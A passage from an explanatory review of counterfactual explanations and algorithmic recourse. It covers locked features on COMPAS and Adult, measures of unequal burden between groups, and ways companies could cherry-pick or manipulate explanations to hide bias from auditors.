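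DiCE can't enforce such links. For one of the models, it returned a change for 57.3% of the rejected applicants, but almost three quarters of those changes were impossible (42.1% of all rejected applicants). For another 21.1% of the rejected applicants, it found nothing even though they had recourse.

Testing the people in a dataset can miss a problem that affects people outside it. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that instead searches for whole groups without recourse, such as everyone within a certain range of ages and incomes. The method works on linear models and needs only the model and a description of the people the model will be used on. The paper applies it to a risk score from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports that this score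 predicts that every male defendant under 21 will reoffend, whatever his criminal history. Outside auditors had examined the score periodically without noticing this.

### What a defendant in the COMPAS file could change

Defendants in the COMPAS file can change almost none of the five features that researchers usually keep. Race is fixed, and researchers generally lock sex as well. The number of priors can only rise. The charge is for a past act, and a prosecutor decides whether to reduce it. Age rises on its own, but too slowly to help someone waiting for a bail decision. Waiting would not have helped the woman with ten priors in any case, because she was already in the oldest age group.

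A complete set of rules would therefore leave almost every defendant with no recourse, but published tests often use much weaker rules. Karimi and colleagues' method found a counterfactual for every COMPAS defendant they tried, but that test only required values to be of the right type and within the observed range. One version of Pawelczyk and colleagues' *CARLA* (2021) locks sex and race on COMPAS, and another also locks age. Neither version locks criminal history, so a method can do well in these comparisons by proposing changes that defendants can't make, such as having committed fewer crimes.

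Changing a defendant's criminal history makes more sense as a test of the model than as advice. Ustun and colleagues argue that if a model uses age and criminal history, defendants should be able to reverse a prediction of reoffending by "clearing their criminal history". Otherwise, the model would predict that some people will reoffend solely because of their age.

Cheon and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 29,400 people released from prison in New York State. They trained models to predict rearrest within three years from 14 features, then let each person's prior arrests fall as far as zero and their participation in programmes rise. Other counts had to stay consistent, so someone with no prior arrests could not have prior felonies. They held demographic features and details of the sentence fixed.

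The reachable sets were too large to list, so the researchers sampled records from them at random. If all of about 300 sampled records keep the original prediction, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 reachable records would change it. By this standard, 17.3% of the people predicted to reoffend had a fixed prediction. The figure may slightly overstate how many would still be flagged with no criminal history, because a clean record could be among the few that would change the prediction.

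To find the cause, Cheon and colleagues unlocked the features one at a time. Predictions became much easier to change when they unlocked age at release or an indicator for drug abuse, and they conclude that the model relied on these features rather than on criminal history. Nobody could act on advice to have been older at release, but a court deciding whether to use the model would want to know whether it relied on age.

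### Usable advice or visible bias

Locking race doesn't stop a model from using it. A lender's model might require longer working hours from Black applicants than from white applicants with the same record. With race locked, a white applicant would learn that working 45 hours a week is enough, and a Black applicant would learn that 55 is. Both could act on the advice, but neither explanation would mention race. Without the lock, the Black applicant might learn that 45 hours would be enough for a white person with the same record.

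Researchers have generally wanted counterfactual explanations both to advise people and to reveal bias. Mothilal and colleagues expect users to freeze features that can't change, but they also recommend the explanations to auditors looking for bias. Karimi and colleagues call a lower age unrealistic, yet in the same paper they treat changes of age as a warning to whoever runs the system. When the evidence of bias is a change that nobody can make, such as a lower age, the same explanation can't also serve as advice.

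A company could instead give the person advice from a search that locks every necessary feature, and show the auditor what happens to the same record as the search unlocks those features one at a time. Comparing the two outputs would reveal more than either alone. The doubled distance for the people in Adult shows how much their predictions depended on age, and by unlocking features, Cheon and colleagues identified the ones that had fixed people's predictions.

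The auditor's output would need its own safeguards, because an ordinary search without locks can change race for no reason or leave it unchanged when the model uses it. It would be better to start by changing only the protected attribute and recording how the score changes. Locked searches can also provide some evidence, since a proof that a person has no recourse suggests that locked features may have decided the case, as they did for the young men in Pennsylvania. But they can't provide this evidence for people like the applicant who needs 55 hours, who has recourse but has to do more.

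One objection to separate outputs is that they could keep evidence of discrimination from the person with the most reason to complain. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people contest decisions as well as change them. Mothilal and colleagues defend showing a defendant changes she can't make. Ustun and colleagues write that a list of changes a person can make does not give the main reasons for a decision. A rejected applicant told to save more money could easily assume that low savings were the main reason for the rejection.

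The arrangement also requires an auditor. A lender has little incentive to pay for a search that might produce evidence against it, and if it controls the results, it can publish the advice and withhold the rest.

Showing people both outputs would address much of this. One list would contain the changes they could make, and the other would show whether the decision would have been different if their recorded race, sex or age had been different. The second list would need a clear label so that nobody mistook it for advice. Ustun and colleagues suggest that a complete list of changes could also reveal grounds for contesting the model itself. For example, the model may be contestable if 15 of the 16 changes that would reverse someone's decision are legally contestable.

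Companies might reply that disclosing more makes their models easier to copy or game. To gauge this risk, Ustun and colleagues propose calculating how many explanations it would take to reconstruct a model. They also point out that American lenders already have to give rejected applicants reasons, and that credit bureaus offer simulators showing how to change a score. The risk is smaller for the second list, since few people can exploit the fact that a model favors another race.

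It also isn't always obvious which features to lock. A single person can marry, but Ustun and colleagues say a model should not treat marriage as an action. Locking marital status in Adult would prevent explanations from advising women to marry, but it would also hide one of the main proxies for sex. Kothari and colleagues suggest that when people disagree about such rules, an auditor can start with the ones everybody accepts. If someone has no recourse even under those, adding the disputed rules can't change the result.

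For models trained on the usual COMPAS features, the conflict between giving advice and revealing bias mostly disappears. Locking the features a defendant can't change leaves her with almost no advice to follow, so a court would lose very little by showing her that a different entry for race would have changed the prediction.

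## When one group has further to go

A lender that requires longer working hours from Black applicants than from white ones may give both groups recourse, but on unequal terms. To look for such differences, researchers measure how far each rejected person is from their nearest counterfactual, then average the distances within each group. They call this average the group's burden.

If rejected women have a higher burden than rejected men, the women would have to change more, as measured by the distance function, to reverse the model's decision. The burden doesn't show why. The model may treat women worse, or the women it rejects may differ from the men in ways that would put them further from any reasonable threshold.

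### Four ways to measure burden

The simplest version comes from Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*. For a group g,

Burden(g) = the average of d(x, x′) over the people in g,

where x′ is the nearest counterfactual that a genetic search finds, starting from random records.

Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse Across Groups*, instead measure the distance to the model's decision boundary, where its prediction changes. For a linear model with weights w and constant b, this needs no search:

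r(x) = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖.

The gap between two groups is then

u = |average r of rejected people in group 1 − average r of rejected people in group 2|.

Because r is a formula, the training algorithm can reduce the gap directly. However, the nearest point on the boundary may not be a record that anyone could have. Gupta and colleagues left out the sets of permitted actions that Ustun and colleagues use, so the smallest change that crosses the boundary can include a lower age or a fractional number of felonies.

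Both versions average only over rejected people, which can hide an improvement. Suppose a lender rejects three women who are 1, 3 and 5 points below its threshold, an average of 3. It then lowers the threshold by one point. The first woman gets her loan, and the others are now 2 and 4 points short. The average is still 3, although all three women are better off.

In 2024, Kuratomi, Lee and colleagues, in *CounterFair*, used a measure that would register this improvement. Accuracy-weighted burden adds up distances only for people whom the model wrongly rejects, and divides by everyone in the group whose true outcome is good:

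AWB(g) = (sum of d(x, x′) over wrongly rejected people in g) / (number of people in g with the good outcome).

If ten women in the lender's data would repay, including these three, the measure falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The measure equals the share of deserving people who are wrongly rejected, multiplied by the average distance for those rejected. A group with four wrong rejections out of ten at distance 1 therefore gets the same score as a group with two out of ten at distance 2.

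All three versions treat features as if a person could change one and leave the rest alone. In practice, someone who earns more will probably save more too. The causal version by von Kügelgen and colleagues includes such effects and counts only what the person has to do:

r(x) = min over θ of c(θ; x) subject to f(x_θ) = y′.

Here θ is an action that sets one or more features to new values, c is its cost, and x_θ is the record after the action has affected other features.

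Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding income and savings, and two applicants are each 3 points short. For the first, each extra point of income adds half a point of savings, so an income rise of 2 is enough. The second applicant's landlord raises the rent with every pay rise, so savings don't grow and income has to rise by 3. Both applicants are equally far from approval on an ordinary distance measure, but their causal costs are 2 and 3.

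With a causal model, researchers can also compare each person with a version of that person as they would have been in another group. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this version the counterfactual twin, and they consider recourse fair to the person if it would take the twin the same effort.

### Equal decisions, unequal distances

A model can make equally good decisions for two groups and still leave one with a higher burden. In an example by von Kügelgen and colleagues, a lender approves everyone whose income is above 0, on a scale where 0 is the average, and these are exactly the applicants who deserve approval. Incomes in both groups are normally distributed around 0, but the variance is 1 in the first group and 4 in the second, so the second group's incomes are spread twice as widely.

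The lender approves half of each group and makes no errors, so demographic parity, equal error rates and equal predictive values all hold. But rejected applicants fall short by an average of σ√(2/π), where σ is their group's standard deviation. The average is 0.80 in the first group and 1.60 in the second.

The decisions can even be counterfactually fair. Suppose a person with background factors U has income U in the first group and 2U in the second. Changing groups never moves anyone across 0, so every decision stays the same. Yet someone who was 0.5 short in the first group would have been 1.0 short in the second. (This works only for yes-or-no decisions. If the lender used a probability of approval that rose with income, the two predictions would differ.)

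Two groups can also have equal burdens when their rejection rates differ. If a model rejects nine in ten people from one group and one in ten from another, the groups have equal burdens as long as the rejected people in both are equally far from the threshold.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider the gap in the lending example unfair because people in one group have to work harder than similar people in the other for the same result. A lender could reply that it did nothing to cause the gap, which comes entirely from the incomes. The researchers largely accept this. They argue that changing the model could remove the gap only by approving everyone or no one, so they suggest changing the incomes instead.

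They simulate a subsidy of 1.5 for everyone in the second group whose income is more than 1.5 below the threshold. Nobody's decision changes, but the average shortfall among rejected people in that group falls from 1.60 to about 0.92, which closes most of the gap. Of the subsidies they plotted for this group, this one closed the gap the most and cost the most. It would also have strange effects on individuals. Someone 1.52 below the threshold would end up 0.02 below it, while someone 1.4 below would get nothing.

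### Burdens on Adult and COMPAS

On Adult, Sharma and colleagues found higher burdens for Black people and people of "Other" race than for the remaining groups. They also ran the search twice for each of 100 people with unfavourable predictions, once with a protected attribute locked and once with it free to change. One person's distance fell from 1.59 to 1.15 when race could change, which they treat as evidence of unfairness, while another's stayed the same. Because a genetic search involves chance, some of these drops could be luck. More seriously, their network reportedly classified 99.2% of the test data correctly, while other models of Adult get about 87%. Something probably went wrong, perhaps a feature that revealed the answer, so these burdens are weak evidence about ordinary models.

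Kuratomi and colleagues found higher burdens for women and non-white people on Adult, and for men and African-Americans on COMPAS. The COMPAS result fits Goethals and colleagues' finding that changing a single feature reversed decisions less often for African-American defendants, who may have been further from the threshold.

Accuracy-weighted burden partly reflects a difference in error rates that was already known. In Kuratomi and colleagues' COMPAS test data, the model wrongly flagged 211 African-American and 73 Caucasian defendants. By ProPublica's counts, Black defendants who were not rearrested outnumber white ones in the file by only about 1.2 to 1. The model was therefore about 2.4 times as likely to wrongly flag a Black defendant as a white one, and the burdens would differ by that factor even if every wrongly flagged defendant had the same distance to go.

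The same is true of Adult, where the model wrongly predicted low incomes for 343 men and 132 women. Men make up about 85% of the people who earned more than $50,000, so women in that group were roughly twice as likely as men to be misclassified as low earners. Women's lower incomes alone can't explain this gap, since everyone in the calculation had a high income. The model may have learned to recognise high earners by features that are less common among high-earning women, such as being married.

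Kuratomi and colleagues describe the COMPAS result as showing that it is harder for African-Americans not to be recidivists. But accuracy-weighted burden covers only people who were not rearrested, so the added difficulty would be in getting this particular model to predict that outcome.

### What a cost gap of 61.53 means

The causal study of Adult reports much larger numbers. Von Kügelgen and colleagues divided people into eight groups by sex, age (under 38 or not) and nationality (American or not), then picked ten people with low-income predictions from each. For each of the 80 people, they computed the action that would reverse the prediction with the least effort, and did the same for the person's seven twins in the other groups. Actions could not change the protected attributes or marital status. On average, the effort required of a person differed from that required of a twin by 24.32,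 and the largest difference was 61.53.

The largest difference was for the married, non-American woman who worked 25 hours a week in sales without pay. The table gives the cost for her and her twins.

| | American, 38 or older | American, under 38 | Non-American, 38 or older | Non-American, under 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.4 | 64.7 | 67.0 (actual) | 68.0 |
| Man | 5.5 | 6.2 | 61.7 | 64.2 |

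These figures mix hours of work with levels of education. The researchers measured the distance between a feature's old and new values without scaling it, so an extra hour of work a week and an extra level of education each add 1. The smallest change available to the woman was to go from 25 to 92 hours of work a week, a distance of 67. As an older American man, she would have needed a professional degree, a distance of 5.5.

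Every cost in the table fits this pattern. The three costs around 6 are for getting a professional degree, and the five above 60 are for working 92 hours a week. It's hard to believe that the second is ten times as difficult as the first. A professional degree takes years, while a 92-hour week means working 13 hours a day without a day off, which hardly anyone could keep up. If the researchers had divided each change by the feature's range, as other studies do, 67 and 5.5 would have become about 0.68 and 0.37. (The cheapest actions might also have been different.)

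Nationality accounts for most of the largest gap. The woman's cost would have been 6.4 if she were American, but still 61.7 if she were a man of the same nationality. These twins have very similar records, and the classifier doesn't use sex or nationality, so the difference in cost probably comes from the estimated causal model, in which a degree seems to do more for an American's work than for a non-American's. That may have been true in 1994, but the researchers fitted the equations to 6,000 records, mostly about Americans.

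The group results are also uncertain because there are so few people. The largest gap in average cost was 33.32, between older American women and older non-American women. If the lowest-cost action for one of the ten women in a group switched from working longer hours to getting a degree, the group's average would fall by about 6. The pair of groups with the largest gap also depends on the measure used. By ordinary distance, it was older American men and older non-American women.

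### Retraining the model

One way to narrow a gap in burden is to train the model again with the gap as part of its objective. Gupta and colleagues do this for support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary so as to leave a wide margin between the two classes. To the usual objective, they add a limit E on the gap:

minimise ½‖w‖² + λE + ν Σ εᵢ subject to −E ≤ r̄₁ − r̄₂ ≤ E,

along with the usual constraints on classification. The εᵢ measure classification errors, r̄₁ and r̄₂ are the two groups' average distances, and λ sets how much the gap matters. The averages cover only rejected people, but who is rejected depends on the model. The program therefore uses the previous model's rejections to train the next one, and repeats.

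In a test on 1,000 records from ProPublica's file, with sex as the protected attribute, the method reduced the gap between men and women by 84% in the training data but only 16% in the test data when used with a linear model. With a more flexible model, the reductions were 99% and 23%. Each record had 402 features, and the model trained on 800 records, so it could easily have learned to close the gap for those people without closing it for others. Accuracy fell by no more than about one percentage point.

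For models without a convenient formula, Gupta and colleagues use a local linear approximation to estimate each person's distance from the boundary. They then retrain the model with lower weights on rejected people who are far from it. If the nearest rejected person has a weight of 1, someone four times as far away has a weight of 0.25. Errors on distant people then matter less, so the boundary can move towards them. With a random forest, this reduced the gap in the COMPAS test data by 43%, but accuracy fell by around 7 points.

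A smaller gap in distance doesn't guarantee a smaller gap in cost. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested Gupta and colleagues' method on simulated data with a known causal model. The table shows one simulation, in which group membership affects some features and those features affect others.

| Support vector machine trained on | Accuracy | Gap in average distance | Gap in average causal cost | Largest gap between a person and their twin |
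|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features, including group | 89.5% | 1.18 | 0.44 | 2.11 |
| All features, with distances equalised | 66.8% | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Only features that group doesn't affect | 67.4% | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Those features plus background factors | 89.6% | 1.07 | 0.70 | 0 |

Equalising distances reduced every gap here but lowered accuracy by 23 points. In other simulations it had almost no effect on accuracy, and sometimes the causal gaps stayed the same or grew. Only the last two models treat every person and their twin alike. The last is also accurate, but it relies on the true background factors, which a real lender would have to estimate.

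The last row also shows how noisy these comparisons are. That model uses only information unrelated to group, so the two groups' average costs should be equal in a large enough sample. The researchers still measured a gap of 0.70, larger than the ordinary model's 0.44. Their sample had 50 rejected people from each group, compared with ten in the Adult study.

Retraining can also equalise burdens without helping anyone. The limit E applies to the difference between the groups, so moving the boundary away from the nearer group satisfies it just as well as moving it towards the further group. An auditor would need to see both averages before and after retraining, and how many people in each group the model rejects.

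### Making the easier advice harder

A company that can't or won't retrain its model could choose different explanations instead. Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Explain it in the Same Way!*, first find the usual nearest counterfactuals and see which group has the higher average distance. For each new person, they draw a distance z at random from that group, then search for a counterfactual that minimises

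d(x, x′) + C₀ · (penalty for the wrong prediction) + C₁ · max(0, z − d(x, x′)).

The last term penalises explanations that require less than z. Their text describes a penalty for requiring more, but the formula and results fit the opposite. They didn't test Adult or COMPAS. The table shows median distances for three of their other tests. The protected attribute was race for the crime data and sex for the other two.

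| Data and model | Usual explanations, by group | Adjusted explanations, by group |
|---|---|---|
| Crime in American communities, decision tree | 1.52 and 1.06 | 1.61 and 1.52 |
| Credit card customers, logistic regression | 0.96 and 0.97 | 1.62 and 1.65 |
| Law students, logistic regression | 1.80 and 1.81 | 2.60 and 2.63 |

In the crime data, the gap shrank from 0.46 to 0.09, almost entirely because the advice for the group with less to do became longer. In the other two tests, there was hardly any gap to remove, and the method made both groups' advice much longer for no benefit.

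Under the formula, when the last penalty is strong, each person's distance becomes roughly the larger of z and their own shortest distance, so some people have to do more and nobody has to do less. Any method that doesn't change the model has the same limitation, because once everyone has their shortest possible explanation, it can close a gap only by giving someone a longer one.

CounterFair, a method by Kuratomi and colleagues, can also choose explanations so that the groups' burdens match. It builds candidate records by combining values from wrongly rejected people with values from similar people the model correctly accepted. A solver then picks one candidate per person to minimise the difference between the highest and lowest group burden. CounterFair achieved equal burdens on all six datasets, including Adult and COMPAS.

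In the German credit data, the model wrongly rejected a woman who asked for 1,842 in credit. When the method equalised ordinary distances, her explanation reduced the amount to 1,490, along with other changes. When it equalised accuracy-weighted burden, the amount fell to 866. Kuratomi and colleagues explain that the larger change makes up for the model's wrongly rejecting fewer women than men (8 compared with 28). She would therefore have to change more, despite being wrongly rejected herself, because the model made that mistake with fewer women.

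Gupta and colleagues anticipated this kind of method and rejected it. They argue that people have a right to choose the easiest route to a better decision. If people do, the equality disappears, and the company could keep it only by withholding the easier advice. A defender might answer that withholding it helps women when places are limited, since men could otherwise take them all before women could qualify. But that would be a reason to change how the company allocates places, and the company would still be giving men worse advice than it could.

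Kuratomi and colleagues warn that equalised explanations can also hide a model's bias. They recommend first measuring the burdens with the shortest explanations, then equalising them only if necessary. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists as one limit of fair explanations that they don't make the model fair. If a company publishes only the equalised version, a woman who compares her explanation with a man's will see no difference, even though the model hasn't changed.

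### Giving both groups the same advice

An auditor can give both groups the same advice and see how often it works, instead of comparing distances. FACTS (Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups), a method by Kavouras and colleagues, does this with rules such as "if the person is a woman, raise her salary to at least $80,000". As Kuratomi and colleagues describe it, the method first finds combinations of features that are common among rejected people, such as divorced people from the EU, and keeps those found in every protected group. It takes possible changes from combinations common among accepted people, then compares how well the changes work for, say, the men and women in each subgroup.

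The basic quantity is the effectiveness of an action a for a group G:

eff(a, G) = the share of people in G whom the model would accept after action a.

If each person may choose from a list of actions, one can compare the share of each group for whom at least one action works. If everyone in a group has to take the same action, one can compare the share for whom the group's best action works. When one action works for half of the women and another works for the other half, the first measure is 100% and the second is 50%. A third measure, equal choice of recourse, counts how many actions work for at least a set share of each group.

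Finding the rules can take a long time. Kuratomi and colleagues left Adult out of their comparison with FACTS and a similar method because they had set a limit of one week per dataset.

In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) used these measures to generate advice rather than to test models. Their program uses reinforcement learning, trying out changes and learning which ones score well, to produce up to five actions for everyone to share. The score rises with the average success rate and the number of actions that work, and falls with the gap in success between groups and the size of the changes. A "hybrid" version also rewards equal choice of recourse. To avoid covering up a biased model, they first trained the model itself to have small gaps in predictions between groups.

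On Adult, with race as the protected attribute, the actions could change capital gains, weekly hours and education. When each person could choose an action, every rejected person in both racial groups had at least one that worked. A single action shared by everyone also worked for all of them. The hybrid version worked for 99% of one group and 100% of the other.

These results are weak evidence about whether the method reduces unfairness, because there was apparently no gap in success to begin with. DiCE, which has no fairness objective, also found a working explanation for everyone it was tested on in Adult. The actions may have been easy to find because people with very large capital gains nearly always have high incomes, but a rejected person can't simply decide to have one.

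The shared action was also demanding. Its average distance, which is the change averaged across features, was 0.19, compared with as little as 0.025 when people could choose. If the average covers all 14 features, changing three of them can't produce more than about 0.21, so the shared action must have required changes close to the largest possible. It gave both groups an equal chance of success partly by requiring almost everyone to change more than they needed to.

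Ezzeddine and colleagues define individual fairness as giving similar people similar explanations, but they measure it by comparing the success rates of two groups whose members can choose for themselves. Two people with nearly identical records could therefore receive different advice without affecting the measure.

### Distance and effort

None of these studies measured how hard people find the changes. Artelt and Hammer add up the absolute changes and call the total a general proxy for difficulty. The formula by Gupta and colleagues can weight each feature differently, but they set every weight to 1 in their experiments.

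The choice of scale can decide which group has the higher burden. Suppose each man a model rejects would need a new occupation, which counts as a distance of 1, and each rejected woman would need to work ten more hours a week. If hours range from 1 to 99, dividing the ten hours by the range gives the women a burden of about 0.1, a tenth of the men's. If the median absolute deviation is 5 hours, dividing by that instead gives the women a burden of 2, twice the men's.

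The same change can take more effort in one group than in another, so better weights would solve only part of the problem. Working ten more hours a week is harder for someone who looks after children, and in 1994 that person was more often a woman. Von Kügelgen and colleagues mention jobs that the law or social pressure keeps some groups from taking. They prove that a model gives fair recourse if it uses only features unaffected by group, but the proof assumes that everyone has the same options and that each option takes everyone the same effort. They acknowledge that this may not hold.

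The objection matters less when burden is used only to test the model. An auditor can recompute the burdens with several distance functions, and if the same group has the higher burden under all of them, the gap is unlikely to come from the choice of function. Comparing the same action across groups is better still, because the auditor doesn't have to decide how many hours of work equal a degree. If working ten more hours a week would reverse the decision for 40% of rejected men and 15% of rejected women, the model responds differently to the same change, however hard that change is.

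Burden can't measure what people actually have to do without information that neither dataset contains, such as how difficult they would find each change. A lender could ask applicants this and weight the changes accordingly. But if women and men gave different answers, accurate weights would also have to differ by sex, and the lender would need to use each applicant's sex to calculate them.

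## Many explanations for one decision, and who chooses among them

Any record that a model classifies differently from the original can serve as a counterfactual, and there are usually a great many. Asking for the closest one narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, because methods measure closeness differently and many can stop before finding the closest record.

*Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024) applies ten methods to the same low-income prediction for a woman in Adult. She is a 26-year-old Native American widow, born in France, who works 40 hours a week in a craft or repair job for local government.

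| Method | New race, sex or age | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| CBR | No counterfactual found | |
| CFproto | Male, 44 | Doctorate, self-employed, service job, 51 hours, "own child", born in Portugal |
| WIT | Black, 29 | Never married, "unmarried", cleaning or handling job, born in Ecuador |
| GeCo | Black, 17 | Married, born in Hong Kong |
| NICE, nearest real person | Black, 43 | Capital gain of $8,614, 43 hours, born in Hong Kong |
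| NICE, most plausible | Black, 43 | Capital gain of $8,614, 43 hours, born in Hong Kong |
| DiCE | 50 | Capital gain of $28,533 |
| NICE, smallest distance | None | Capital gain of $8,614 |
| NICE, fewest changes | None | Capital gain of $8,614 |
| SEDC | Male, 39 | Master's degree, never married, "wife" |

(Five of the methods also change her survey weight.)

Four methods change her race, two change her sex, and three change neither. A company that didn't want to mention race or sex could use one of those three and still give a true explanation.

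The race changes are poor evidence of bias, though. All four change her race to Black, and in two of them this was unnecessary, since the last two versions of NICE show that a capital gain of $8,614 was enough by itself. Someone who saw only the GeCo record might suspect that the model favors Black applicants, while the SEDC record alone might suggest that it favors men.

### What selects the explanation

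The distance function accounts for some of these differences. WIT and the first version of NICE both return the nearest real person with the other prediction, but they found different people, probably because they measure distance differently. A search that improves a record step by step can also return different counterfactuals depending on where it starts.

Some methods also rely on chance. One mode of DiCE takes a feature at random, gives it a value from another person's record and checks the prediction. If changing one feature doesn't work, it tries two, then more, and stops at the first success. A different random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random choices, can therefore produce an explanation with different features. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025) points out that the choice of model is also partly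 arbitrary, because a developer can often train several equally accurate models for the same task.

To measure the disagreement, Brughmans and colleagues used 40 datasets, with two models for each and 200 people per model. For each person, they computed

exclusion = (features missing from at least one explanation) / (all features),

span = (features changed in at least one explanation) / (all features).

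On Adult, exclusion was 100% for both a random forest and a neural network, meaning that for any feature a company wanted to keep out of an explanation, at least one method left it out. Including a chosen feature was harder, with a span of about 60%.

Exclusion is high partly because explanations are short. Two explanations that each change a single, different feature are enough to give 100%. Exclusion is also measured one feature at a time, while a company with something to hide might need one explanation that omits race, sex and marital status together. The woman in the table had three such explanations, but her case doesn't show how common they are.

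A pairwise comparison is less sensitive to this. On average across the 40 datasets, another counterfactual method left unchanged about 52% of the features that DiCE changed when explaining a random forest, and 57% when explaining a neural network. The type of model made little difference to the overall level of disagreement, so replacing a neural network with a random forest would not remove the problem.

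A company could defend almost any of these methods. *CARLA* compared 11 methods and found no overall winner, and on Adult the best method depended on the test. For the neural network, Growing Spheres was fastest and changed locked features least often. It samples records at random in a widening area around the original. CLUE produced records with the most neighbours that the model also predicted to have high incomes. AR-LIME made no unnecessary changes, but it found a working counterfactual for only 28% of people.

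### What a lender can't see about an applicant

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that even an honest lender who wants to give each applicant the most useful explanation would have to make assumptions about people's lives that it cannot check.

A method that looks for the smallest change has to decide how changes in different features compare. Lenders usually take this scale from their training data, so two lenders with different data could give the same applicant different explanations. In one example, a year in a job counts the same as $5,000 of income at one lender and $10,000 at another. Suppose both would approve an applicant if she earned $8,000 more or stayed in her job for another year. At the first lender, the raise has a distance of 1.6 and the year has a distance of 1, so the lender tells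 her to wait. At the second, the raise has a distance of only 0.8, so the lender tells her to earn more.

The lender also has to assume that an applicant can change one feature without changing another. If it tells her to raise her income and she moves to a better-paid job, her length of employment goes back to zero, and the model may reject her again. She may not know that the model uses length of employment, because the explanation left it out. If she instead stays in her job and waits for a raise, her income and length of employment both increase, so she may need a smaller raise than the explanation stated.

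Other parts of her life matter as well. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance won't stay in the old one to qualify for a loan.

A lender could collect information about applicants' health, families and plans, and use it to choose which explanations to give each of them. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, since the lender would have to invade people's privacy to respect their choices. They compare it with hiring a lawyer. Clients tell lawyers very private things and let them make important decisions, but a lawyer, unlike a lender, has a duty to act in the client's interest.

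Giving people several explanations avoids some of this guesswork and lets the applicant pick the change that suits her. Wachter and colleagues suggested in their original proposal that a varied set might be more helpful than the single closest counterfactual. However, a company that wants to keep its model secret has a reason to stop at one or two explanations.

American credit law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, in practice no more than four. To find them, the official commentary suggests comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. This tends to pick out the applicant's worst features, whereas a counterfactual search tends to pick out whatever is easiest to change. An applicant with a very short credit history and an income slightly below the threshold could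 be told "credit history" under the first method and "income" under the second. Barocas and colleagues warn that a counterfactual explanation could hide a decision that depended largely on race, and leave the applicant believing that the result had been under her control.

### When the company has a reason to choose badly

Some lenders will not want to give the most useful explanation. Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders set interest rates as well as approving loans, so an explanation has to be for a loan at a particular rate. A lender could choose the rate that earns it the most, and an applicant who follows the advice might never learn what would have got them a cheaper loan.

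The conflict is stronger when the explanation could serve as evidence against the company. Brughmans and colleagues contrast medicine, where doctor and patient usually want the same thing, with lending, where a bank may prefer the explanation that is hardest to challenge. Switching between methods is only one way to influence an explanation. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) identifies six stages at which a company can do so, starting with the data it uses to train the model.

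In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could detect cherry-picking. They call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best available under the rule the company actually uses to rank explanations. An auditor knows only the rule the company says it uses, and the company can choose which rule to disclose after seeing the results.

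In one of their examples, a lender rejects a 30-year-old woman with a temporary contract and an income of €25,000. One counterfactual makes her a man earning €28,000. Another keeps her a woman but gives her €26,000, a permanent contract and an age of 31. If the rule is to change as few features as possible, the first is better, with two changes instead of three. The lender can avoid it by saying that it minimises distance. After scaling, the distances are

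√(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044 for the first,

√(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025 for the second.

Both rules are standard, so the auditor would have no obvious reason to object to either.

Hinns and colleagues then simulated an audit on Adult. The company used a random forest and ran DiCE with ten seeds, giving ten candidate explanations per person, and it avoided choosing any that changed sex, family relationship or marital status. When it claimed to choose the closest candidate, an auditor with the code and seeds could see that it often didn't. When it claimed to choose the candidate with the fewest changes, checking the explanations for the first ten people revealed nothing, because so many candidates tied. Among the first 100 people, the company had passed over a candidate with fewer changes for eight.

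The researchers conclude that detection is extremely limited in practice. This test seems more encouraging for an auditor with full access, since checking 100 explanations instead of ten was enough. But a company could also have tried hundreds of seeds and disclosed only the ten that suited it. Rerunning its code would then reproduce its explanations perfectly without revealing anything about the discarded runs.

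An auditor without the seeds is much worse off. Hinns and colleagues compared ordinary DiCE runs with runs that could not change the three sensitive features, using 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the search. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted explanations changed fewer features on average than the ordinary ones. Because DiCE stops at its first success, barring some features can lead it to shorter explanations. So an auditor can't assume that a company hiding something will produce longer or stranger explanations than an honest one.

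People who have only their own explanations, such as rejected applicants who compare notes, can detect very little. One exception is when a company claims to use a simple model. For example, if its explanations imply that a higher income helps women but hurts men, the explanations can't all have come from a linear model in which income has a single weight.

### Training a model to mislead the search

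A company can also tamper with the model itself. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks whose explanations seemed to require about equally difficult changes from two groups, although much easier changes would have worked for the favored group.

The trick exploits searches that improve a record step by step, such as the one by Wachter and colleagues and the gradient-based version of DiCE. These searches stop when no small step improves the result, so the counterfactual they find depends on where they start. The researchers designed the model so that the search finds a distant counterfactual from an ordinary record but a near one from a slightly altered record. A company could make this small alteration to the favored group's records before generating their explanations. In one illustration, the alteration changes a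 man's age by half a year. An auditor who runs the usual search on the unaltered records would find similar burdens for both groups.

Slack and colleagues tested this on data about crime in American communities and on German credit data, not on Adult or COMPAS. In the crime data, with the search by Wachter and colleagues, the average distance was about 35 for both mainly Black communities and other communities. After the alteration, it fell to 1.8 for the other communities, a twentyfold reduction. Across four searches and both datasets, the reductions ranged from 1.8-fold to 20-fold, and the manipulated models were at most about three percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones.

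They also tried three defences on the crime data.

| Defence | Effect on the manipulation | Accuracy of the manipulated model |
|---|---|---|
| Add random noise to the record before searching | Reduction in distance falls to 1.2 times | Falls from about 81% to 75% |
| Let the search change fewer features, down to 59 of 99 | Easier explanations disappear | Barely changes |
| Use a model with a quarter as many parameters | Reduction becomes much smaller | Falls from 80% to 72% |

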